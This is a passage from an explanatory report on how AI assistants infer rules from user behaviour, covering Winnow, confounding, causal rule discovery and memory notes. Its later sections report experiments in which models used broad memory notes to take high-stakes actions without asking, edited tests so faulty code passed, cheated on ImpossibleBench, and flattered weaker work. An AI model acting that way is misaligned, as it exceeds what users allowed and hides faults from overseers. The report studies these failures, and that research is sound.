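Testing keeps accidental rules out. Winnow, an algorithm that Nick Littlestone published in 1988, instead lets every feature influence the predictions but limits the number of mistakes that irrelevant ones can cause. For n yes-or-no features, a simple version works as follows:

1. It gives every feature a weight of 1.
2. For each invitation, it adds up the weights of the features that are present. If the total is at least n/2, it predicts a refusal.
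3. If it predicted an acceptance and the user refuses, it doubles the weights of all the features present.
4. If it predicted a refusal and the user accepts, it sets those weights to 0.

Suppose the user refuses exactly those invitations that have one particular feature. Winnow never sets that feature's weight to 0, because the user never accepts an invitation that has it. Each time Winnow fails to predict a refusal, it doubles this weight, and after fewer than log₂ n doublings the weight alone reaches n/2 and Winnow predicts every refusal. Each of these mistakes adds less than n/2 to the total of all the weights, while each wrongly predicted refusal removes at least n/2. The total starts at n and can't fall below 0, so wrongly predicted refusals can outnumber missed ones by at most two. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

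2 log₂ n + 2.

If only one feature can lead to a refusal, Winnow makes at most 12 mistakes with 40 features and at most 32 with 40,000, so adding 39,960 irrelevant features raises the maximum by only 20. If any of r features out of n can lead to a refusal, the limit is 2r log₂ n + 2 mistakes.

Because extra features do so little harm, a designer can also give weights to combinations of features. Blum did this with pairs of feature values when he adapted Winnow to the calendar records from CAP. His version could also predict answers with many possible values, such as a meeting's location. It was faster and more accurate than CAP's decision trees. Blum also showed that it could be more accurate if it made predictions for only some of the meetings. This would suit an assistant that acts unasked, since the assistant could leave the doubtful cases to the user.

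The guarantee assumes that the user follows one fixed rule and that the log contains the features that rule depends on. Real users are less consistent, so practical versions of Winnow reduce weights gradually instead of setting them to 0. Winnow also learns only by making mistakes, and twelve wrong replies to invitations may be too many if the assistant sends replies without asking. If "from sales", "on a Thursday" and "from 16:00" always occur together, Winnow raises their weights by the same amount, so it doesn't choose between them.

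### Longer memories

An assistant that keeps rules as sentences in its prompt may also have too many. Gan and colleagues tested this with eight preferences on their AppWorld-P benchmark, again using Claude Haiku 4.5. The preferences included starting text messages with a greeting, making payments private and saving songs to a playlist rather than liking them. A model had put the preferences into words in response to specific complaints. After a complaint about an unsigned message, for example, it wrote "Text messages should be signed with your first name."

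Gan and colleagues put between 0 and 150 of these statements into the prompt, in shuffled order, and ran 360 trials for each number of statements. With no statements, the assistant violated the preferences in about 77% of applicable cases. The rate fell to 20% with 10 statements, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150 statements. One preference, a limit of five words per text message, could conflict with what the task required, and another was redundant. Without those two, the rates were lower but followed the same pattern.

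To explain the rise, Gan and colleagues derive a limit on the errors that come from having too little evidence for each statement:

1. The memory contains L statements, each about a different yes-or-no preference. The assistant has n pieces of feedback and divides them equally, so each statement rests on floor(n/L), which is n/L rounded down.
2. Each piece of feedback is correct with probability 1/2 + g, independently of the others. The number g, which is above 0 and at most 1/2, measures how much better the feedback is than a coin toss. The assistant goes by the majority.
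3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the majority is wrong about a given statement is at most exp(−2g² floor(n/L)).
4. The probability that at least one of the L statements is wrong is at most L times as large.

The expected violation rate therefore exceeds that of the best possible memory of the same size by at most

L exp(−2g² floor(n/L)).

The table shows this for 200 pieces of feedback, each with an 80% chance of being correct (n = 200, g = 0.3). The last column gives the exact probability that a given statement is wrong, counting ties as errors.

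| Statements (L) | Feedback per statement | Limit on extra violations | Probability that a given statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.03 |

A violation rate can't exceed 1, so the limit of 3.3 for 20 statements is uninformative. The limit is loose partly because it counts a single wrong statement as a complete failure, even though on average only about 3% of the 20 statements would be wrong. It is still correct that the risk of error rises with the number of statements. With a fixed amount of feedback, each additional statement leaves less evidence for the others and adds another chance of error, which is also why a longer search needs a stricter test.

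The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Gan and colleagues drew every memory from the same pool of statements, so a longer memory did not leave less feedback for each statement. They also reused statements when the pool ran out, so the longest memories contained repeats. The rise may come from less accurate wordings further down the pool, or from the difficulty of following a long, repetitive prompt.

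The experiment also does not measure the harm done by coincidental rules. Every statement, even a badly worded one, concerned a preference that the simulated user really had. A memory inferred from behaviour could also contain rules such as "decline whatever arrives before noon", which would make the assistant do things the user never wanted. To measure that harm, researchers would have to add false rules to the memory and count the wrong actions that followed.

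## Telling a correlation from the user's reason

More data will expose most coincidences, but the link between the sales team and the user's refusals will last for as long as the weekly call stays on Thursday at 16:00. Until then, "decline calls from sales" will predict every answer to that call correctly, although the user has nothing against the sales team. Before an assistant adopts such a rule, it has to separate three claims:

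1. The condition predicts the behaviour. When an invitation comes from sales, the user declines it.
2. Changing the condition would change the behaviour. If another team had sent the same invitation, the user would have accepted. A regularity of this kind is a causal regularity.
3. The user wants the rule followed.

### Where the claims come apart

A condition can predict behaviour without causing it. Google's Personal Intelligence, introduced in January 2026, lets its assistant, Gemini, draw conclusions from a user's emails, photos and other Google data together. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume they love golf, when they go because they love their son. Golf predicts where this parent goes, but if the son switched to tennis, the parent would be at the tennis court. Woodward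 suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf", which corrects the false belief but doesn't give the true reason. An assistant might then stop mentioning tournaments the parent wants to attend.

A condition can also cause behaviour that the user doesn't want to continue. Suppose someone answers work messages in bed whenever their phone lights up. They would stop if they turned off the notifications, so the notifications cause the behaviour. But they may regret the habit, and an assistant that drafted replies at midnight would make it worse.

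Circumstances can force users to do things they would rather avoid. An employee may work through lunch whenever a colleague's shift has no cover, but would stop if someone filled it. An assistant that learned to reserve the lunch hour for work would help make a temporary burden permanent. In the declined-meetings example, the school run is also forced on the user, but the user does want the assistant to keep that time free. Knowing that a circumstance caused the behaviour therefore doesn't settle whether the user wants a rule about it.

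### Prediction and intervention

Confounding is a lasting correlation between a feature and the user's behaviour that exists because something else produces or accompanies both. In the declined-meetings example, the weekly call is the confounder because its invitations come from sales and it falls on Thursday at 16:00, when the user has to be at the school.

*Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken, 2020) distinguishes prediction from causation using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which X happened to be x. P(Y | do(X := x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x and kept everything else fixed.

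The user declined all five invitations from sales and none of the other fifteen, so

P(decline | sales) = 5/5 = 1 and P(decline | not sales) = 0/15 = 0.

Now imagine changing the sender on all twenty invitations without moving any of them. The user would still decline the five that clash with the school run, whoever had sent them:

P(decline | do(sales)) = P(decline | do(not sales)) = 5/20 = 0.25.

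Knowing either the sender or the time slot can change the predicted probability of a decline from 0 to 1, but only the time slot affects what the user does. The user would decline all twenty invitations if they were moved to Thursday at 16:00, and accept them all if they were moved to other times.

These calculations use the user's reason, which the assistant doesn't know. To infer it, the assistant would need to see how the user answers a sales invitation at another time, or another team's invitation for Thursday at 16:00, and the log contains neither. Another hundred weeks of the same call would make the estimate of P(decline | sales) more precise, but wouldn't show whether the user declines because of the team or the time. Testing the rule on later invitations doesn't help either, because the correlation is just as strong in them.

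Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove a similar point about logs of language model use in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. Users' characteristics can affect both which model they choose and how they judge its answers, so comparing the logged scores is misleading. A small randomised experiment and a simulator that replays the models on stored requests are enough to identify how good each model is. The comparison is valid without the large log, which only makes the estimate more precise.

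### Three situations that separate the rules

To tell the rules apart, the assistant needs situations in which the sender, the slot and the school run no longer coincide. The table shows three, and the second and third take place in term time.

| Situation | "From sales" | "Thursday from 16:00" | "Sales, Thursday, from 16:00" | "Thursday from 16:00, in term time" | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
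| The usual sales call, during a school holiday | decline | decline | decline | accept | accepts |
| The sales call, moved to Tuesday morning | decline | accept | accept | accept | accepts |
| Another team's invitation for Thursday at 16:00 | accept | decline | accept | decline | declines |

"From sales" is wrong in all three situations, despite its perfect record. The rule with all three conditions is wrong in two, and "Thursday from 16:00" is wrong only in the holiday situation. Each of the other four of Apriori's seven rules gives the same answers as one of these three. "On a Thursday" and "from 16:00" both match "Thursday from 16:00", so the assistant would need another case, such as a Thursday morning meeting, to tell them apart.

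All seven rules fail during the holiday because none of them includes the school term. The assistant would learn from the user's acceptance that a condition is missing, but not which one. It might conclude that the user has warmed to the sales team, or that this acceptance is an exception. Only an assistant that had thought of the school term could learn the right condition from this case.

### Causal rule discovery

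Several researchers have adapted rule learning to look for causes in existing records. *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (2015) uses association rules to find candidate causes, then tests each one as a cohort study would, by comparing groups that differ in the candidate cause but are otherwise alike. The quality of the results depends on which other variables the groups are matched on.

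Budhathoki and colleagues give a more exact account of which variables these should be. Their example is a drug that appears to work because men recover more often than women, with or without it, and are also more likely to take it. Comparing men with men and women with women removes the illusion. Their method generalises this comparison:

1. The analyst chooses an outcome, the features that may appear in a rule's condition, and the control variables, such as sex in the drug example.
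2. A program divides the records into groups that share the same values of the control variables.
3. Within each group, it compares how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds and when it doesn't.
4. It averages these differences over the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If z stands for a group, the estimated effect is

 Σ [P(outcome | condition, z) − P(outcome | no condition, z)] × P(z).

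5. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when there are few cases, and searches for the rules with the highest remaining effect.

The result is causal only if the variables meet four requirements. The outcome must not influence the features in the condition. Those features must not influence the control variables or one another, and nothing outside the records may influence the features. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know all the causal links, and recommend using subject knowledge to remove variables that would break the requirements.

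In the declined-meetings example, the slot can serve as the control variable when testing "from sales", because the weekly call affects the user's answer only through its time. In each group, the method's score is

(a + 1)/(m + 2) − (c + 1)/(n + 2) − 1/√(m + 2) − 1/√(n + 2),

where m invitations meet the condition and the user declined a of them, and n do not meet it and the user declined c of those. The last two terms are the margin for uncertainty, at the setting that Budhathoki and colleagues use in their experiments. The table gives the weighted average of these scores for "from sales".

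| Records | No control variable | Controlling for the slot |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 invitations | 0.18 | −0.58 |
| Unlimited records with the same pattern | 1 | −0.21 |

Without a control variable, the rule's score rises the longer the call continues, but with one it never rises above zero, because each group contains only sales invitations or only others, which leaves nothing to compare. "Thursday from 16:00" gets the same scores when the sender is the control variable, so the method correctly favours neither rule. A few different cases would be far more useful than any number of repetitions. If the user accepted four sales meetings at other times and declined four calls from other teams on Thursday at 16:00, the score of "Thursday from 16:00" would rise to 0.04, giving the assistant some evidence for it.

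A causal conclusion can also depend mostly on the assumptions. Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to a list of *Titanic* passengers and found that being a woman in first or second class had the largest effect on survival, 0.58. But they judged that none of the recorded variables was a confounder and used no control variables. Their calculation was therefore an ordinary comparison of survival rates with a margin for uncertainty, and the claim that it measures a cause rests on their judgement. They acknowledge that causal inference from observation alone is impossible without assumptions.

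### Causal confusion in imitation and reward learning

Robotics researchers met the same problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and never learn to look for pedestrians. On the road it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked, so a program that can't see the dashboard drives better.

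To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained programs on simulated control tasks and Atari games, and let some of them see the expert's previous action. All the programs predicted the expert's recorded actions with almost no error, even in cases held back from training. But those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better. In a driving simulation they cite from another group, a program that knew the car's past positions also made better predictions but had almost twice as many collisions.

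An assistant that reads its own log could make a similar mistake. If it declines the sales call and later counts that refusal as the user's, it treats its own action as evidence for its rule.

De Haan and colleagues propose testing the possible causes. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets of possible causes, so they trained a single network that could act on any of them. They then either let it act and kept the sets that led to good results, or asked the expert about the situations in which the network's actions varied most from set to set. On the two simplest tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the right causes. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, but not in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified environments in which the researchers had planted the misleading feature.

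Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in programs that learn what a person values. Such a program receives pairs of performances, each marked with the one the person prefers, and learns a score that explains the choices. A robot then learns to maximise that score. They used three simulated tasks, each with a predefined true score, and generated 52,326 preferences per task from the true score.

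| Task | Preferences predicted correctly in new pairs | Success when maximising the learned score | Success when maximising the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction was therefore almost always an improvement, and the program learned to reward it without limit. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, and this received a higher learned score than feeding them. In the reaching task, removing features that did not affect the true score improved the robot's performance considerably.

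These experiments show that a very large record and a high score on new cases of the same kind don't protect against confounding. The learned scores ranked the recorded attempts almost perfectly, but their error became harmful when the robot used them to choose actions that nobody had recorded. A calendar assistant has far fewer possible actions and is unlikely to find anything as strange as the spoon behind the head, but its actions also create new situations.

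Researchers still use planted correlations to test language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added an agreeable opening phrase to 80% of the answers people preferred and 20% of those they rejected. A method that separates causal from non-causal features was less sensitive to such cues than competing methods. However, the preferences came from a general dataset rather than one person's history.

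### Language models and users' histories

Recent tests that give a language model a user's history mostly measure how well it predicts the user's behaviour, rather than how well it handles confounding. In *APeB* (2026), models had to pick out the item a user had bought from similar alternatives. In 500 sampled sessions, they did substantially better with the user's own history than with a stranger's, which helped hardly more than no history at all. The models were therefore using information about the individual, but they could score well by predicting the purchase, whatever the reason for it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also takes its correct answers from public records of people's decisions.

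Other tests add distractions to the history. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) supplies logs of a simulated user's activity, with or without noise, from which the model must infer a hidden profile. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) adds casual chat and one-off actions, with the instruction that this noise "should not introduce new user preferences". Adding noise makes a real pattern harder to see, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise confounding, where a clear pattern has a misleading explanation. A model could therefore do well on all four tests and still conclude that the parent at the golf course loves golf.

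A direct test could adapt the matched histories that Chen and colleagues used to study silence. Two users would have identical records but different reasons for their behaviour, and a later event, such as the sales call moving to Tuesday, would require a different action for each. A model that hadn't been told the reasons could act correctly for both users only by asking them.

Google found in testing that Gemini sometimes attributed another person's tastes to the user (Venkatachary, *Building Personal Intelligence*, 2026). For example, it might infer a love of heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets the user bought for their brother. Gemini may also treat an order as final when the user has returned the item, and it sometimes overlooks corrections. Google doesn't report how often these errors occur.

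Filtering out unusual behaviour is unlikely to help. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model summarise a person's lasting tastes, so that a program can ignore exceptions such as a blockbuster they watched with friends. That works when the misleading behaviour is rare. But the parent has hundreds of golf photos, so a filter would keep them and might remove the few photos that show what the parent does when the son is away.

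### Four ways to learn the reason

An assistant can wait for circumstances to change. When the sales team moves its call for its own reasons, the user's next answer distinguishes "from sales" from the rules about the slot, without troubling anyone. But the change has to be independent of the user. If the sales team moved the call because the user kept declining, the user might now attend out of courtesy. Several things may also change at once, as during a school holiday, when colleagues are away and there are fewer meetings.

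The assistant can ask the user for a reason. "I have to collect my child" explains all five refusals and suggests that the rule may apply only in term time. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested whether stated reasons help in training robots' reward models. Its method gives more weight to features that fit the stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", and less to the rest. When the misleading correlations changed, models trained this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained with competing methods.

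Questions work better when they concern the right feature. A person who demonstrates a task may ignore a feature because it doesn't matter to them or because they weren't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that the demonstrations alone can't show which. The robot in that paper explains which features it is unsure about, which prompts the person to demonstrate them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot asks about such features itself, and in a simulation and a user study it learned the person's true priorities faster than with standard questions. But if the robot is wrong about which features are unclear, it asks about the wrong ones. The tests also involved only a few relevant features. A calendar assistant that had never considered school terms wouldn't know to ask about them.

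The assistant can run a small trial that is easy to undo. With the user's approval, it might ask the sales team to hold one call on Tuesday morning. If the user attends, "from sales" is wrong. When behaviour varies from day to day, the assistant should repeat the trial on randomly chosen days, so that no outside circumstance can influence both the timing of the trial and its result. In a related technique from robotics, described in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the starting state of a simulated system and used this to find misleading features without questioning the expert. A trial can show what changes the user's behaviour but not whether the user likes the result, so it can establish the second claim but not the third.

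Finally, the assistant can use background knowledge to suggest explanations that the log doesn't contain. A language model's training text includes many parents who leave work early to collect children, but few people who refuse meetings because of the sender's department. A plausible explanation may still be wrong for this user, though, and *CausalFlip* (2026) warns that models can score well on tests of causal reasoning by relying on misleading correlations in the wording. *NextQuill* (2025), a method for personalising a model's writing, also takes its causal assumptions from common knowledge. Its designers say it remains valid if there are no unobserved confounders, which a calendar assistant can seldom assume. Background knowledge is therefore better for choosing what to ask or try than for replacing the answer.

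### CALO and the forgetful user

The gap between behaviour and wishes also runs the other way, since people sometimes fail to do what they want to do. CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was an office assistant that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. Judah, Dietterich and colleagues (2009), in *User Initiated Learning for Adaptive Interfaces*, gave it a component that reminds users of steps they meant to take, such as attaching a file to an email:

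1. The user demonstrates the task, marks the step they tend to forget and chooses when the reminder should appear, for example on pressing "send".
2. The user can point out fields or keywords that are likely to matter.
3. CALO works out from old emails when the user intended to take the step. It uses the rule

 the user took the step ⇔ the user intended to, and did not forget.

4. It assumes that the user forgot nothing, so an email without an attachment becomes an example of not intending one. It leaves out emails that don't settle the matter. A forwarded email, for instance, can have an attachment that the user didn't add.
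5. From these examples, it learns to estimate the probability that the user intends the step. It shows a reminder if this is high enough and the user seems to have skipped the step.

The assumption in the fourth step is sometimes false, or the user wouldn't need reminders. Judah and colleagues argue that people forget rarely enough for the learning algorithm to still work. That is reasonable if people forget at random. But if the user regularly forgets attachments when writing to one client, CALO may learn that they don't intend to send that client any, and fail to remind them when a reminder would help. Because CALO keeps intention and action separate, it can represent the user forgetting an attachment they meant to send, but it can't detect this from the emails.

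Judah and colleagues tested the component on 340 emails from one user. They calculated how many times worse forgetting has to be than an unnecessary reminder before the reminders are worth having:

break-even ratio = (1 − q) × F / (q × f × T).

Here q is how often the user intends the step, and f is how often they forget a step they intended. T is the share of intended cases that CALO recognises, and F is the share of other cases that it mistakes for intended ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user means to attach a file to 20% of emails and forgets to in 10% of those. If CALO recognises 80% of the intended cases and raises a false alarm in 4% of the others, the ratio is 0.032/0.016 = 2.

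With the largest training set and the user's keywords, the ratio was about 2 for attachments and about 10 for marking an email's importance. The first result is useful because most people would find a forgotten attachment more than twice as annoying as a needless reminder. For importance, the ratio was lower without the keywords. When Judah and colleagues replaced the three most useful keywords with random words, predictions of importance also became significantly worse, even though CALO adjusted its settings automatically. People's accounts of what matters can therefore mislead an assistant too, so the assistant should check those accounts against people's behaviour.

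### When prediction is enough

Many useful assistants know nothing about their users' reasons, which suggests that prediction may be all an assistant needs. The argument has four premises:

1. The assistant should do what the user would have done.
2. The rule predicts what the user does.
3. Conditions will stay as they were when the assistant learned the rule.
4. Mistakes are cheap, and the user can notice and reverse them.

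The first premise holds for most routine choices, such as where to file an invoice, because people have no wish to act differently. It fails for behaviour they don't want, such as a regretted habit, a missed lunch or a forgotten attachment. In these cases, more accurate predictions make matters worse because the assistant reproduces the unwanted behaviour more faithfully.

An assistant can check the second premise by testing the rule on new cases, but only on the kinds of cases that arise, and the rule "from sales" passes that test every week.

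The argument depends mostly on its third premise. De Haan and colleagues accept that a program can rely on misleading correlations without harm if it meets the same conditions in use as in training. As long as the sales call stays on Thursday at 16:00 in term time, "from sales" and the user's real reason lead to the same answer, so knowing the reason would change nothing. The premise fails when the call moves or the holidays begin. The assistant can also cause it to fail. If the assistant declines the call every week without comment, the sales team may offer another time, which the assistant will also decline.

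Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the assistant does with its prediction. Suppose a correct action saves the user s, a wrong one costs them c, and the assistant is right with probability p. Acting is worthwhile if

p × s > (1 − p) × c.

An assistant that is right 95% of the time should act if a mistake loses the user less than 19 times what a correct action saves. If declining an invitation takes ten seconds, a mistake can cause up to about three minutes of trouble. Misfiling an invoice may well cause less than that, but offending a client with a refusal will cause more. CAP's suggested defaults easily met this premise, so they remained useful even when a new semester made the third premise false.

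The value of p also applies only to the conditions it was estimated under. If the sales team moves its call to Tuesday morning, the accuracy of "from sales" on that call falls from 100% to 0% within a week, and the assistant could not have predicted this from its record. Where a mistake would be serious, an assistant that has only predictions should therefore suggest or draft, and not act unasked until it has some evidence about the reason.

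## How a rule spreads beyond the situations it came from

An assistant can infer a rule from good evidence, get the user's reason right, and still do harm by applying the rule too widely. In the declined-meetings example, the user does want Thursdays free from 16:00, but only in term time. Assistants that write memory notes are prone to this error because it is easy to leave a rule's limiting condition out of a short note.

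### Warranted, written and applied scope

Liang and colleagues compare three sets of situations: the warranted scope, which past interactions justify; the written scope, which the note's wording covers; and the applied scope, in which the assistant acts on the note.

Suppose the user has mentioned the school run, which justifies refusing Thursday invitations from 16:00 in term time. If the assistant writes "keep Thursdays free from 16:00", the note also covers the holidays. Refusing a Thursday meeting in August would then be an error of writing, because the assistant followed a note that was too broad. If it also refused a Wednesday meeting at 16:00 because it took the note to mean that the user dislikes late meetings, that would be an error of reading, since the note doesn't cover Wednesdays.

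In Liang and colleagues' minimal example, acting at once is right in only one context, c₀. If a note omits c₀, the rate of harmful actions rises from 0 to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the situation x the assistant meets is not c₀.

When an assistant forgets a rule's condition, how often it is wrong depends on how many later cases the condition excluded. Suppose a rule about Thursday invitations applies only in term time, which lasts 39 weeks a year. If the user receives one such invitation every week, an assistant that forgets "in term time" will be wrong in 13 of 52 cases, or 25%. If a permission covered only one small chore, and one later task in fifty resembles that chore, an assistant that applies the permission to every task will be wrong 98% of the time.

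A full transcript doesn't lose conditions in this way. Its written scope is by definition the warranted scope, so any unwarranted action based on it comes from misreading it. For example, an assistant can read "Thursdays in term time", infer that the user is protective of family time in general, and start declining Saturday events.

A rule that spreads too far often leaves out the occasion that prompted it. In an example from the guidelines for auditing notes in *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, a user asks once for code in ANSI C, an older standard of the language, and the assistant notes that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C. A rule can also leave out whom it applies to. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) warns that an assistant may extend one user's valid preference to somebody else or to a group decision. For example, it might wrongly move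 a whole team's meetings because one parent does the school run on Thursdays.

### Permission given during a chore

Liang and colleagues' permission experiment began with 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. For each chore, a model was given a memory tool and a reminder to keep a note about the user. When the model first asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six versions of "just do it, you don't need to confirm with me". The model then finished the chore and wrote its note. Pairing every chore with every reply produced 120 sessions for each model.

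The researchers put each note into a new session, in which the same model faced a simulated task with much higher stakes. There were 300 of these tasks:

- In 200 tasks, half from everyday life and half from coding, a look at the situation revealed a reason to go back to the user before acting.
- In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem.

A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. The instructions for the new session also told the model to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the model took it without asking or checking.

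In one case, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking, and the model noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, a user asked it to apply a month-end payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. The model applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note, but questioned the account in all ten runs without it.

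The table gives the share of unsafe actions in the 200 tasks where the model should have asked the user. Some sessions had no memory, some had a transcript of the chore, and some had the model's own note.

| Model | Everyday: no memory | Everyday: transcript | Everyday: note | Coding: no memory | Coding: transcript | Coding: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | <1% | 34% | 79% | 1% | 33% | 81% |
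| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | <1% | 11% | 49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 6% | 9% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | <1% | 2% | 5% |

The permissions all came from coding chores, but they led to about as many unsafe actions in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding. Opus 4.8 took far fewer unsafe actions than Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 took very few. Opus 4.8 did no worse with its notes than with transcripts, which suggests that most of its errors arose in reading rather than in writing the notes.

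Users had waived only the need to ask them for confirmation, but the notes also led models to skip checks that would have bothered nobody. In the coding tasks with an optional check, Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking 66% of the time.

Standing rules made up 69% to 94% of each Claude model's notes. A judge model rated 93.0% of 599 notes broader in scope than the original instructions, by an average of about two levels on a scale from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting others).

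In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for speed rather than waiving confirmation, with remarks such as "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limits the request to the task at hand, but only 32 of 575 notes included that limit. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%.

### Why narrower notes hardly helped

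Broad wording is not the whole problem. Models with narrow notes, at level 2 or below, still took unsafe actions at a rate of 0.791, compared with 0.860 for broader notes at level 4. Both rates are well above every model's average except Sonnet 4.6's, so the comparison probably describes that model.

This may be partly because these notes were not very narrow. The median instruction was at level 1, so a level 2 note was already somewhat broader. But a level 2 note still falls well short of a general permission for irreversible actions, and the unsafe rate was only seven percentage points lower. Much of the overreach must therefore have come from how the model read the note.

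A model can disregard a limit it has written down. After deleting a file, Opus 4.7 wrote a note that the user preferred action over confirmation, but that a quick, silent safety check was still fine. A user later asked it to remove a failing step from a storage process. In all ten runs with the note, the model removed the step without asking, which opened confidential case files to everyone with an account.

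The way a memory reaches the model may add to the problem. In these tests, the model read an introduction to the note describing it as coming from earlier sessions and loading automatically at the start of every session. A model could reasonably infer from this that the note matters for the present task, even if the note describes a single event. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave open why models overgeneralise from accurate transcripts.

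Results from GPT-5.6, the one model from another company, provide some evidence that how an assistant reads its notes matters. Only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule, yet its notes still increased unsafe actions in both everyday and coding tasks. A user who reviewed such notes might well approve them and still face the same risk. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend testing any remedy on both what the assistant writes and what it does.

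### Kindness, criticism and test repairs

Rules about feedback spread in the same way. In one set of sessions, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In another, the user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. The models wrote notes and later reviewed the user's mathematics, arguments and poems.

After the requests for kindness, all five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. Four of them also missed more mathematical errors. The complaints had the opposite effect. Without memory, the models reported flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments, but with the complaints in memory, Sonnet 5 did so in 65% and Fable 5 in 54%. Fable 5's caution with permissions therefore didn't extend to its judgement of other people's work.

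A further experiment is closer to inferring a rule from repeated behaviour, because nobody told the models what to do. In each of ten sessions, a program was correct and locked against changes, but its test was out of date. The right repair was to update the test, and the models often recorded this in their notes as a procedure. The researchers then used 50 new cases in which the program was still locked but had a faulty safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights, and the test correctly detected the fault. The models should have left the test alone and reported the fault.

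| Model | Faults hidden: no memory | With transcripts | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5's figures are low partly because a safety filter ended many of its sessions, and the researchers counted those as not hiding the fault. When they excluded these sessions, its rate of hiding the fault with notes was 9%.

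The ten sessions fit two rules equally well: update a test when someone has deliberately changed the program, or update any test that fails. More sessions of the same kind could not have distinguished the two, yet many notes stated something close to the broader rule. A single session was enough for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to hide over half of the faults. With transcripts, most models hid hardly any, perhaps because the transcripts still showed why each repair had been right.

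The notes also affected behaviour on a separate benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the specification and the instructions forbid editing the tests. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with notes, while Fable 5's rate barely changed. In one run, Opus 4.8 first remarked that the task differed from the pattern in its notes. After a failed submission, it decided that the pattern matched after all and changed the test. Opus 4.8 had done much better than Opus 4.7 with permissions but cheated more with notes, so a newer model isn't safer with every kind of rule.

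These figures all come from scripted sessions and constructed tasks. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks outside the warranted scope, so the results show how often models fail on such tasks, but not how often the tasks arise in ordinary use. The tests also loaded a single memory automatically, whereas real assistants may search through hundreds. Adding an unrelated user profile to the note hardly changed the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although a longer profile reduced Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions because fewer of its notes then stated a standing rule.

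The permission experiment also contains no tasks in which following the note would be right, so a model that ignored every note would get a perfect score. Fable 5's harsh reviews show that it does use some notes, but its low rate of unsafe actions could result either from recognizing the limits of the permission or from giving the note little weight. To tell these apart, a test needs both situations where the remembered preference applies and situations where it doesn't.

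### True preferences in the wrong place

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how models use preferences that are accurate and still current, so any mistake lies in how the model applies them. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) sorts preferences by whether they should dominate an answer, support it alongside general suggestions, or have no bearing on it. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the model should ignore the preference.

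When a preference had no bearing on the request, people classified it correctly 86% of the time. The models did so 6% to 38% of the time, although they were prompted to judge whether each memory applied. Choosing among the three labels at random would give 33%, so most of the models were clearly biased towards using whatever they remembered. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%.

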